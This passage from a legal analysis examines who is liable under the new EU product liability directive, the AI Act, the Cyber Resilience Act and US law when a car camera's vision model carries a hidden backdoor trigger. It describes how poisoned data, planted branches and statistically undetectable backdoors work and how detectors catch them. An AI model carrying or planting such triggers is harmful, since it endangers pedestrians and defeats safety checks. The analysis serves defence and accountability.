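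If the trigger was in the model before the workshop modified it, the workshop can avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. A mechanic who replaced a bumper can easily prove this, but fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so the workshop may be unable to identify an unaffected part. It would have a better chance if the backdoor were in the network's structure. Childress and colleagues explain that such a backdoor relies on fixed connections rather than learned weights, and ordinary fine-tuning does not change those connections.

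Hacker and Holweg propose settling such disputes by testing both the original model and the modified one. If the original also produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer is liable. If only the modified model does, the company that modified it is liable, and if both companies contributed, both may have to pay. A hidden trigger could make this comparison misleading. A general vision model does not decide when to brake, so a rule planted in it might have no visible effect until someone trains the model to detect pedestrians. The original would seem clean even though an attacker had tampered with it. It would be fairer to fine-tune the original again on images known to be clean and check whether the failure recurs.

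### Free and open models

The camera supplier in the example downloaded a free model, which may protect the model's publisher from liability. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because lawmakers did not want to hamper research and innovation. National lawmakers have little room to change this. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* notes the same exemption in the German draft, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed Germany's implementing law in October.

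The exemption does not extend to companies that use the software commercially. Under recital 15, a victim can hold the manufacturer that built the free software into its product liable for defects in that software, but not the people who wrote it. The European Parliament and Council give the technical reason that the writers never placed a product on the market. There is also a practical reason, which is that the camera supplier chose the model, earns money from it and can design the camera so that one wrong output does not injure anyone. A researcher who posted the model online may not know that it is in a car.

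Whether a publisher is exempt depends on what counts as commercial. inno3's *Open Source and AI* stresses that giving software away does not by itself exempt a publisher, since EU law also covers free products supplied in the course of a business.

| How the publisher releases the model | Probable position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A university or charity posts it for anyone to use | Exempt, unless the release is part of a commercial activity |
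| A company charges for it | Covered |
| Users pay with personal data, which the company uses for advertising | Covered |
| Research use is free, but businesses must buy a licence | Covered for businesses that pay, and probably for others |
| A company gives the model away and sells hosting or support for it | Unsettled |

Recital 14 explicitly covers personal data, except data used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For paid business licences, a court might look to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. These treat such licences as a way of making money from a model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The guidelines interpret a different law, so the court would not have to follow them.

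The last row matters most, because companies publish many of the most widely used open-weight models. The publisher can point to recital 14, under which posting software on an open repository does not normally count as placing it on the market. The pedestrian can point to recital 26, which includes products given away in a sponsoring campaign because they still serve an economic purpose. He has the better argument if the company released the model mainly to attract customers to its paid service. His argument is weaker if the company's research team published a model that the company does not otherwise use or sell. No court has decided the question, because the directive is only now taking effect.

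Liability depends more on whether a model's publisher acts commercially than on whether the model is truly open source, which people dispute when the publisher releases the weights but not the training data. A publisher with no commercial activity has not placed anything on the market, whatever its licence says, and a commercial publisher cannot use the exemption even if its licence is fully open. Supplying the software "as is", without any warranty, does not protect a commercial publisher from the pedestrian's claim, because Article 15 prevents contracts and national laws from limiting a victim's claim.

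The exemption means the camera supplier and the car maker bear the whole loss from a poisoned free model. Under Article 14, a company that has paid can recover from other companies liable under Article 8, but not from an exempt publisher. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, called for a separate liability law to cover non-commercial open-source AI as well, but the Commission later withdrew its proposal for that law.

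### The attacker and the insider

The attacker is most to blame, but Article 13 does not let the companies subtract his share from what they owe the victim. Suppose a court found him 90 per cent responsible for injuring a pedestrian, with damages of €2 million. If each party owed only its own share, the pedestrian would get €200,000 from the companies and would have to find the attacker to collect the rest. Under Article 13, the pedestrian gets the full €2 million from the companies. They can still pursue the attacker under national law, but they bear the risk of never finding him. This is reasonable, because they can check their suppliers and spread the cost over many cars, while a pedestrian can do neither.

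The car's owner is also a third party in the pedestrian's claim. If the trigger was in the car from the start and the owner ignored an update that would have removed it, the car maker still owes the pedestrian the full amount. But the court could reduce the award to €1.8 million if it found the pedestrian 10 per cent to blame because he stepped out while looking at his phone. An owner injured in his own car after carelessly ignoring the update could also lose part of his compensation.

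Sabotage by an employee does not excuse the employer. The court asks whether the camera was defective, regardless of whether an outsider or an employee made it so. Recital 49 does excuse a company if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the company's will, for example if a thief sold prototypes awaiting destruction. But the camera supplier chose to sell its sabotaged cameras, even though it would not have sold them if it had known about the trigger. The employee would be personally liable under national law for deliberate harm, but few employees could pay €2 million.

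In the United States, a third party's crime can sometimes free a careless company from liability, if a court decides that the crime was the real cause of the harm. Much depends on whether the company should have foreseen the crime. In 1999 a federal appeal court rejected claims against makers of fertiliser products that terrorists had used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In 2003 a federal judge allowed claims against Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001 to proceed. The claims were that Boeing should have made cockpit doors stronger, and the judge considered it foreseeable that hijackers would break in. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect.

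An attacker who plants a backdoor commits the first crime before the car is sold. That tampering made the car defective when it reached its buyer, so it cannot have interrupted a chain of events that began with the sale. Only a later act could do so, such as the attacker sticking the trigger on a van to cause a crash. The pedestrian could answer that this is exactly the danger that made the camera defective. His case would be stronger than the one against the fertiliser makers, whose products were not defective before the terrorists misused them. If an innocent delivery driver put the sticker on the van, there was no second crime to interrupt the chain.

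American employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their job, but a court might decide that sabotage out of spite is not part of it. This would matter if the pedestrian sued for negligence. Under strict liability, he could base his claim on the camera's condition when the supplier sold it.

### American rules for component makers

Under the Third Restatement, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. A camera with a hidden trigger is defective in this sense, so its maker is liable if the trigger causes harm. The maker of a sound component can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into a product's design and this made the product defective. Sellers of raw materials such as sand or steel are not normally responsible for what customers build, but the Restatement makes an exception for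 contaminated materials. A poisoned general vision model resembles contaminated material more than clean steel, which weakens any claim its publisher might make to be treated like an ordinary seller of raw materials.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that a software vendor is less likely to be liable if its client substantially changed the software. A vendor may also have a defence if the defect came from the client's specifications. Neither point would help a camera supplier whose model already contained the trigger when the car maker bought it, unless the car maker had specified the poisoned model or data.

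An American victim may also recover less. Many states have limited the rule that each liable company owes the whole amount, and in some a jury may assign part of the blame to the criminal. The victim then has to collect that part from someone who may never be found.

### Dividing a €2 million award

Suppose the camera supplier had licensed its model from a commercial model supplier instead of downloading a free one, and a European court awarded the pedestrian €2 million. The car maker, the camera supplier and the model supplier would be jointly and severally liable under Article 12, so the pedestrian could demand the full sum from any of them, but could not collect more than €2 million in total. He would probably choose the car maker, which is easy to find and can afford to pay.

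The car maker can then claim contributions from the other two. The directive leaves their shares to national law. Say the court assigns 20 per cent to the car maker for letting a single camera control the brake, 30 per cent to the camera supplier for failing to check the model, and 50 per cent to the model supplier because the attacker got in through its systems. The car maker recovers €600,000 from the camera supplier and €1 million from the model supplier, which leaves it with a cost of €400,000. The result changes if the model supplier does not pay:

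| Situation | Car maker bears | Camera supplier bears | Model supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pay their shares | €0.4 million | €0.6 million | €1 million |
| The model supplier is insolvent, and the others split its share in proportion to their own | €0.8 million | €1.2 million | Nothing |
| The car maker has waived its claim against a small model supplier | €1.4 million | €0.6 million | Nothing |

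The pedestrian receives €2 million in every row. German law follows the second row, where the remaining debtors cover a share that nobody can collect. In a country without such a rule, the car maker might have to cover the missing €1 million alone.

The waiver in the last row comes from Article 12. A manufacturer that builds software into its product can agree not to seek recourse from the software's maker, if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. EU law defines these enterprises as having fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting linked and partner companies. A start-up that later grows keeps the protection, but a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

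It matters to a small model supplier who signs the waiver. The model supplier deals with the camera supplier, but the car maker is most likely to pay the pedestrian first. Article 12 refers to the manufacturer that agreed to the waiver, so a waiver signed only by the camera supplier would probably leave the car maker free to claim the €1 million. No waiver binds the pedestrian, who could demand all €2 million from the model supplier. The model supplier could then recover the other companies' shares from them, but it would need a separate indemnity clause to recover its own.

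Bertuzzi points out that large AI companies could ask for similar waivers in their licences. Article 12 does not protect those agreements, so their effect would depend on national contract law. If courts upheld the waivers, a small company that built on a large company's model could end up paying for a defect it did not cause and could not have found.

Collecting from a solvent model supplier abroad can be almost as hard as collecting from an insolvent one. The car maker may have to ask a court in the supplier's country to enforce the €1 million judgment. The supplier might also argue that it never placed its model on the EU market, which is a defence under Article 11. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* describes a related rule in the Commission's AI Act guidelines. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, the company that brings the model in can become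 responsible for the provider's duties. The liability directive has no such rule, so a court would have to decide whether selling a model to a foreign camera company that exports to Europe is enough to make the developer liable.

The pedestrian risks going uncompensated only if every company he can claim against is unable to pay. This could happen if a foreign manufacturer sold a few thousand cars through a small importer that went bankrupt after the first large claims. Article 8 allows member states to compensate such victims from a national scheme, preferably without using public money, but does not require them to set one up.

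## Defences based on undetectable triggers and on certification

A company covered by Article 8 can still avoid paying if it proves one of the exemptions in Article 11. The car maker will probably argue that nobody could have found the rule about the sticker. It may also claim that the rule was added to the car after the sale, or point out that the authorities had approved the car.

### What counts as undiscoverable

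Lawyers call the first argument the development-risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), a company is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A car maker therefore cannot rely on this defence merely because it had never heard of trigger inversion.

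This standard comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Commission had complained about a British statute that excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to find the defect, which sounded like a test of ordinary care. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that read the statute that way. But it explained that, under the defence, an industry's usual practice does not matter, and the producer is presumed to know the most advanced science, provided that knowledge was accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

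Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, accepted that a European manufacturer could not realistically know of, for example, a study that a researcher in Manchuria published only in a local Chinese journal (quoted in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*). But he thought that a single scientist's warning, if accessible, was enough to make a risk foreseeable. Much of the research on backdoor detection is in English and free to read online, so a car maker could hardly call it inaccessible, though it could say that of a detector that a rival keeps secret.

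The car maker might add that it could not have run any published detector because the camera arrived sealed. Its lack of access to the files is a weakness in its purchase contract and does not change the state of scientific knowledge.

Under the 1985 directive, courts considered the state of scientific knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The new directive adds the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control. Under recital 19, that period lasts for as long as the manufacturer can send the car software updates. Suppose the car went on sale in 2027, researchers published a detector for such triggers in 2029, and the car hit the pedestrian in 2031. If the manufacturer could still update the car, the defence should fail because the detector had been published.

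The maker could reply that Article 11 joins the date of sale and the period of control with "or", so it may choose the earlier. But knowledge usually grows, so a defendant with that choice would nearly always pick the date of sale, and the words about the period of control would have almost no effect. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which also supports the pedestrian.

### Which countries allow the defence

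Article 18 lets a member state keep an existing rule that denies the defence if it notifies the Commission by this December. A state that wants to introduce such a rule must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it by a public interest such as health or security, and show that it goes no further than necessary. It must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

In June 2026 the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported how far the member states had got:

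| Member state | Stage in June 2026 | Development-risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Draft bill | Excluded, as under its previous law |
| Hungary | Law adopted | Kept, but limited for pharmaceuticals |
| Germany | Draft bill, since passed | Kept in the draft, except for genetic engineering products |
| Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden | Draft laws | Kept |

Thirteen other states, including France, Spain, Poland and Luxembourg, had made no significant progress. Luxembourg excluded the defence under the 1985 directive and may keep that exclusion. Of the exclusions in the table, only Finland's would cover a car's camera. Faegre Drinker mention no state that had singled out software or AI.

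### A known danger in an undetectable item

Suppose the pedestrian sues in Germany or the Netherlands, and nobody could have found the backdoor in this camera, although researchers have known for years that models can contain backdoors. The defence could require that the general danger was impossible to discover, or only that the fault in the item that caused the injury was. Courts have disagreed about this in cases involving defective bottles and infected blood.

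In June 1990 a nine-year-old German girl was picking up a bottle of sparkling water when it exploded and damaged the sight in her left eye. The bottler refilled about 15,000 bottles an hour and inspected them by eye, by machine and under pressure. Experts said no system could catch every hairline crack. The German Federal Court of Justice, or BGH (1995), held that consumers still expect bottles without such cracks. It confined the defence to dangers in a product's design that nobody could yet recognise. The defence therefore does not cover a faulty item that slips through production, and in any case the danger of refilled bottles was well known. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1997), took a similar view of strict liability when the cap of a mineral-water bottle shot off. It considered it irrelevant whether the maker could have avoided the production fault or noticed it in time.

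The fullest discussion is in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), an English High Court case brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. About one bag of blood in 100 carried the virus. Doctors knew of the risk, but for much of the period nobody could tell which bags were infected, because scientists had not yet identified the virus or had no test for it. The blood authority argued that the defence was meant for exactly this situation.

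Mr Justice Burton disagreed. In his view, the defence protects a producer against unknown dangers. Once accessible information reveals a danger, anyone who continues to supply the product does so at his own risk, even if he cannot identify the bad items. Unlike the German court, he thought a production fault could qualify for the defence while its cause was still unknown. The claimants won compensation that Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* put at more than £6 million.

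A court in Amsterdam had reached the opposite result two years earlier in *Scholten v Sanquin*. A patient received blood infected with HIV during heart surgery. The donor had probably caught the virus so recently that no test could detect it, a risk the blood foundation put at one in a million. The court found the blood defective because the public expected it to be free of HIV, but allowed the defence. According to *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999*, published by BIICL, a British institute for comparative law, the court thought the defence covered dangers the producer could not avoid as well as dangers it could not know about. BIICL considers this wrong.

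A reasonable argument supports the Dutch reading. Article 11(1)(c), the exemption for defects that arise after the sale, plainly concerns the defect in the particular product that caused the damage. Article 11(1)(e) uses the same word, "defectiveness", so one might expect the same meaning. Burton saw the force of this argument under the 1985 directive, which used "defect" in both places, but did not find it decisive. The Dutch reading also seems fairer to a producer that did everything science allowed.

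The argument against the Dutch reading is stronger. A producer that knows of a danger can insure against it, include the cost in its prices, change the design or stop selling. Lawmakers gave innovators a defence because none of this is possible for a danger that nobody has imagined. The Dutch reading would also reward suppliers for using models that are hard to inspect, since the less anyone could discover about a model, the safer its supplier would be from claims.

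The EU's highest court has not settled the dispute. The BGH declined to refer the question to it, partly because it thought this was a matter of German law. BIICL's note on the case, *Bundesgerichtsgof, 9/5/1995*, calls that reason implausible. The English judge also declined to refer the question, as CMS's *English Hepatitis Litigation* records. His judgment does not bind courts in the EU, and a company facing claims over a million cars would have strong reason to press for a ruling from the EU court.

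### Both readings applied to backdoors

If the defence covers only unknown dangers, the car maker will lose. Researchers had described backdoors by 2017, when Gu and colleagues published the paper that Kaneko cites for triggers made of a single fixed token. That was nine years before the first products covered by the new directive. Laboratory work can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, so the danger counts as known even though nobody has publicly traced an injury to a backdoored model.

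The car maker might then describe the danger more narrowly, conceding that everyone knew about poisoned images but arguing that nobody knew about rules that appear only when conversion software prepares a model for a particular chip. The hepatitis case weighs against this argument too. Doctors had known for years that transfusions could transmit some unidentified form of hepatitis, and the judge treated that as knowledge of the risk although the virus still had no name. A warning that models can contain concealed rules is at least as specific. The argument would be stronger if the tampering resembled nothing in the published research.

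In Germany, the BGH's distinction between production and design would probably not help the maker. The maker could argue that every camera contains the trigger, so the fault lies in the design, and design faults can qualify for the defence. But Hogan Lovells' *Kommentar zum BGH-Urteil vom 05.02.2013* (2013) quotes a later judgment in which the BGH explained that even for a design, the court looks at the general risk that comes with it, not the specific fault in the product that did the damage.

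The car maker has a real chance under the Dutch reading, but it must prove that the trigger was undiscoverable, not just that its own scan found nothing. The pedestrian's expert would run other published detectors on an archived copy of the model, and if one of them exposed the sticker, the defence would fail. Showing that detectors often miss such triggers would not be enough either. If a method catches 60 per cent of them, the state of knowledge made discovery possible, even if the method misses this one. In the Amsterdam infected blood case, by contrast, no test of the time could have detected the infection.

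The car maker's experts might therefore cite *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), which proves that whoever trains a certain class of network can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights statistically almost the same as those of an honestly trained model. Nobody can reliably tell the two apart by examining the finished file, however much computing power they have. The trainer keeps a secret that lets them change any input into a very different one that the network treats as nearly identical. Assuming that standard cryptography is secure, nobody without the secret can find such pairs in a practical amount of time.

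That is close to what the Dutch reading requires, but the proof has conditions. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must keep small changes small and large changes large. The car maker would have to show that its camera's network meets these conditions and contains this kind of backdoor, which seems unlikely for an ordinary vision model that a supplier has fine-tuned. The trainer also introduces the secret through the random numbers used for the first layer. Someone who had supervised how the trainer generated those numbers might have discovered the tampering, and Article 11 does not require discovery to come from studying the finished product. Bogdanov and colleagues also make the general danger better known, so a company that cites them weakens its position under the English and German reading.

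| Facts | If only unknown dangers qualify | If undetectable items also qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A published detector would have found the trigger before the sale | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| A suitable detector appeared after the sale, while the maker could still update the car | Defence fails | Defence probably fails |
| No accessible method could have found the trigger before the accident | Defence fails | Defence succeeds |
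| The weakness was of a kind that nobody had described | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |

### Triggers that enter after the sale

The exemption in Article 11(1)(c), for defects that arise after the sale, is often a strong defence for a mechanical part, since a careless mechanic may damage a brake hose that was sound at the factory. It is much weaker for the camera, because Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect is due to software, a related digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

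A related service is one that the product needs for some of its functions. If the camera relied on a remote server to recognise unusual objects, and someone poisoned the server's model, the car maker could not avoid liability by arguing that the car itself had not changed. The same applies to a model that continues to learn on the road, because recital 50 includes machine-learning algorithms among the software for which the manufacturer remains responsible.

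A missing update matters when researchers discover the trigger after the sale. The directive does not oblige a manufacturer to provide updates (recital 51), but a manufacturer that leaves a known vulnerability open cannot rely on the defence. Car makers could try to limit their exposure by ending support after a few years. Announcing this would probably not be enough, because the test under Article 4 is whether the manufacturer is able to supply updates, and a company may still be able to do so long after it has stopped.

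The car maker can still use the defence if the owner changed the car without its agreement. Suppose the owner installed a driving model from an internet forum, and that model contained the trigger. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely because it made the installation technically possible or failed to forbid it. The car maker would still have to show that the forum's model was in control when the car hit the pedestrian, which would require a reliable record of what software the car was running.

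Article 11(2) removes the defence from any economic operator when the software is within the manufacturer's control. A dealer that is liable because it could not name its supplier might therefore have to pay for damage caused by a poisoned update that it had no power to stop.

### What a careful company would have spent

These exemptions do not apply if the pedestrian sues for negligence, where he has to show that a company was careless. He may need to sue the data vendor on that basis, or a publisher whose free model falls outside the directive. A business whose delivery van the car damaged would also need another basis for its claim, because the directive does not cover property used only for work.

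Courts decide whether a precaution was reasonable by weighing its burden against the harm it would probably prevent. In a 1956 English case that Burton quotes, Lord Reid described this as weighing the size and likelihood of the risk against the expense and difficulty of the precaution. The American judge Learned Hand had given a formula in 1947, under which a person who omits a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If a test finds only some backdoors, *P* × *L* has to be multiplied by the share it finds.

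Take a scan that costs €40,000 and catches 60 per cent of backdoors, and a camera model whose backdoor, if it had one, would cause €200 million of harm across all the cars that use it. The scan is worth its price only if backdoors are common enough:

| Chance that the model has a backdoor | Expected harm without the scan | Expected harm the scan prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | €40,000 | €24,000 | Costs more than it saves |
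| 1 in 3,000 | About €67,000 | €40,000 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1,000 | €200,000 | €120,000 | Saves three times its cost |

The result depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows, so lawyers for each side would choose the figure that suits them. A court can still use the calculation to identify what is in dispute. If the parties agree that the risk is well above 1 in 3,000, the supplier should have paid for the scan, whatever the exact figure is.

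False alarms make scanning more expensive. If 5 per cent of clean models fail the scan and each failure takes €200,000 of engineering work to investigate, the average cost rises by about €10,000, to €50,000, and the scan breaks even at a risk of 1 in 2,400. A second scan is worth less than the first because it can find only what the first missed. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a second scan with the same detection rate and independent errors would prevent another €48,000 of expected harm, slightly less than the €50,000 it would cost.

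The supplier's duty can also grow after the sale. Suppose the supplier had good reason to put the risk of a backdoor at 1 in 5,000 when it shipped the camera, then received three reports of cars that failed to brake for pedestrians in clear weather. If the reports raise that risk to 1 in 100, the scan would prevent €1.2 million of expected harm, assuming that most of the harm is still to come. Refusing to spend €40,000 on the scan would then be very hard to defend.

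A supplier that fails to scan its models is not excused because other suppliers don't scan theirs either. In a 1932 case, coal barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the forecast. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

The pedestrian must also show that the scan would have made a difference. American courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. Judged by detection rate alone, a scan that catches 60 per cent of backdoors meets that standard, but one that catches 40 per cent does not, even if it cost so little that skipping it was plainly careless. Running the scan on the archived model would give him better evidence, because it would show whether the scan detects the sticker trigger.

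German law gives the claimant some help. In the bottle case, the BGH said that bottlers must carry out checks that would significantly reduce the risk, even if those checks would miss some dangerous bottles. A bottler that neglected them would have to prove that the fault arose after the bottle left its hands. If German courts applied this rule to models, it would help when the camera supplier and the car maker each claim that the trigger got in while the other had the software.

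The judges also examined how the inspections worked in practice. Staff had to check about four bottles a second for damage, dirt, filling and labels, and the court thought it highly unlikely that they would notice a chip a few millimetres wide. A supplier that relies on one engineer to review thousands of scanner warnings within a week should expect a court to ask whether the engineer could realistically have spotted the trigger.

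### Compliance and official approval

The authorities had to approve the car's type before it went on sale in Europe, but that approval is not a defence to strict liability. Article 11(1)(d) protects a company only if the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements, and recital 49 adds that compliance must be precisely the reason for the defect. The maker would need something like a regulation that forced it to install a particular model that turned out to be poisoned. A rule that the camera must detect pedestrians would not be enough, because it did not cause the model to contain the trigger.

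The blood cases show how little weight official approval may carry when a court decides whether a product is defective. The Dutch foundation had followed the relevant guidance, but the court said that this had no bearing on what the public could expect. The English blood authority had a legal duty to supply hospitals and could not withdraw its product, but Burton did not lower the standard for it. Under the new directive, a court must consider the relevant safety requirements, so a company can cite its compliance with them. But compliance does not create a presumption that the product was safe, even though breaching a mandatory rule can create a presumption that it was defective.

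In a negligence case, a certificate is better evidence because it suggests that the company took care. Its value depends on what the certifier tested. A certificate based on ordinary driving scenes provides very little evidence about a trigger absent from those scenes, and a company that knew this cannot claim to have relied on the certificate.

American law starts from a similar position. Under the Third Restatement, a court may consider a product's compliance with safety regulations but can still find the product defective. Some states protect manufacturers more. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk that caused the harm, although the victim can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

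Federal law can also override a state claim, which American lawyers call pre-emption. For cars, this is the exception. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but under the federal safety statute, meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from liability under the common law, the law made by judges. The Supreme Court still blocked a driver's claim that her 1987 car should have had an airbag in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices at the time. To rely on pre-emption, the car maker in the sticker case would have to find a federal decision that deliberately left it free to use this kind of camera without further protection.

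Approval protects manufacturers most when the product is a medical device. In 1996 a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Riegel's claims under New York law could not proceed. Congress had barred states from imposing safety requirements on such devices that differ from the federal ones, and the court held that a jury verdict under state product liability law would impose such a requirement.

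The ruling does not apply to most AI devices, because they enter the market by an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker cleared this way, because the FDA had compared it with older devices but had not set safety requirements for it. A patient harmed by a hidden trigger in scan-reading software cleared through 510(k) could therefore usually sue.

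Suppose instead that the trigger was in an implant with premarket approval, whose software controls when it shocks the patient's heart. *Riegel* still allows claims that a manufacturer violated federal requirements. If someone poisoned the model after the FDA's review, the patient could argue that the implant no longer matched what the agency had approved. If the trigger was already in the software the manufacturer submitted, the implant is the one the FDA approved, and the patient may have no claim for its design, even though the FDA's reviewers were no more able to notice the trigger than anyone else. A European patient with the same implant could still sue its manufacturer under the directive.

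## What current product safety and cybersecurity rules require

The car's approval does not protect its maker from the pedestrian's claim. The rules behind that approval may help the pedestrian, because a breach of one of them can lead a European court to presume that the car was defective. A rule that required someone to look for the trigger would therefore be useful to him. Several EU laws now deal with tampering, and the AI Act mentions poisoned data and models. But none of these laws prescribes a backdoor test, and the AI Act's wording does not apply directly to cars.

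### Article 15 of the AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, AI systems classed as high-risk must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. The provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

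This wording covers the most familiar ways of planting a backdoor. A branch that conversion software adds after training is neither data nor a pre-trained component, but Article 15 also mentions "model flaws", and the general duty to resist manipulation should cover such a branch. It is less certain that the article covers sabotage by an employee, who is not obviously an unauthorised third party. However, the sentence on poisoning is not limited to third parties, so an authority could reasonably apply it to insiders too.

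A natural trojan is a hidden trigger that arises without an attacker. Nolte and colleagues explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that machine-learning researchers study unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an adversary caused them. Article 15 of the Act instead covers attacks in paragraph 5 and errors and faults in paragraph 4, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to them. A provider that finds a trigger may not know which paragraph applies, but the trigger is a compliance problem under either.

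The Act doesn't set a detection rate or name a method. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds only that solutions should fit the system's risks and context. The provider's technical documentation must describe any pre-trained models used, the origin of the training data, test results and cybersecurity measures. Under the Act, a provider could still argue that checking the source of its data was enough and that weight analysis was too unreliable to be appropriate, though this argument would be weak for a safety component built on a model from an unfamiliar developer.

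Who checks compliance depends on the product. For AI in a medical device, it is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates to assess products. For a stand-alone system, such as a safety component that helps manage road traffic, the provider normally checks compliance itself.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards, which would have left companies to prove compliance without a finished benchmark.

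If a company lawfully sells one unit of a product model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A scanner that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without anyone assessing it under Article 15. Replacing its AI model to remove a backdoor might count as a significant change and make the new requirements apply to the scanner. Even if the manufacturer left the AI model in place to avoid this, other safety laws would still require it to act on the backdoor.

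The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that only assist users or improve performance do not serve a safety purpose. But a backdoor can make a harmless-looking feature dangerous. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift may seem safe because the lift still works when the software crashes. If the software can also move the lift, the company should assess the harm that the worst possible command could cause, as well as what happens when the commands stop.

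### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It excludes cars, but it would apply to a networked version of the camera if the supplier also sold one for factory robots, to stop a robot's arm when a worker comes within reach.

From 11 December 2027, the supplier must design the camera for a level of cybersecurity that matches its risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, a definition broad enough to include a planted trigger. Because the second duty covers only known vulnerabilities, it is much weaker against a backdoor that nobody has found. The supplier's risk assessment should still consider such a backdoor, because under recital 51, makers of high-risk AI products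 should take data poisoning into account.

Article 13 is more useful. It requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over components from other companies, including free software that its authors never sold. Recital 34 lists four possible checks, and a manufacturer should consider at least one of them:

- whether the component has a CE mark, which declares that it meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
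- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests.

The first three checks would reveal little about the published vision model inside the camera. A free model may have no CE mark, an update history does not show what the weights contain, and a database can list only reported flaws. Since the level of diligence depends on the risk, a supplier whose camera keeps a robot from crushing someone should find it hard to justify skipping the additional tests.

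The supplier must also draw up a software bill of materials, a list of at least the top-level software components in the product. A factory owner could learn from it which published model the camera uses, if the supplier treats the model as software, but the supplier need not list the training images. The Act defines software as computer code, so a supplier might argue that a file of weights does not belong on the list, though leaving it out would defeat the list's purpose.

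Most manufacturers can assess their own products under the Cyber Resilience Act, but they must keep the risk assessment and test reports in case the authorities ask for them. For a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies instead. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. This does not extend to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, so a natural trojan could still put the system in breach.

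The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

How the supplier learns of the trigger makes a large difference:

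| What the supplier discovers | Must it notify the authorities? |
|---|---|
| Its own scan finds a trigger, with no sign that anyone has used it | No, unless the cause was a severe security incident |
| Reliable evidence shows that an attacker used the trigger to stop a camera from detecting a worker | Yes |
| An intruder altered the training images or the update system | Probably, as a severe incident |

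In the first case, the supplier must still fix the flaw and tell whoever maintains the affected component. This helps other users of a poisoned public model only if the maintainer passes the warning on. In the second case, the 24 hours start when the supplier becomes aware of the attack, but the supplier may have no reason to suspect one if the component fails silently.

The third case depends on the Act's definition of a severe incident. One test is whether the incident could introduce malicious code into a product. Another covers harm to the integrity of important data or functions, which include a camera's ability to detect people. This second test matters because a supplier might argue that poisoned weights are not code.

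### The Machinery Regulation

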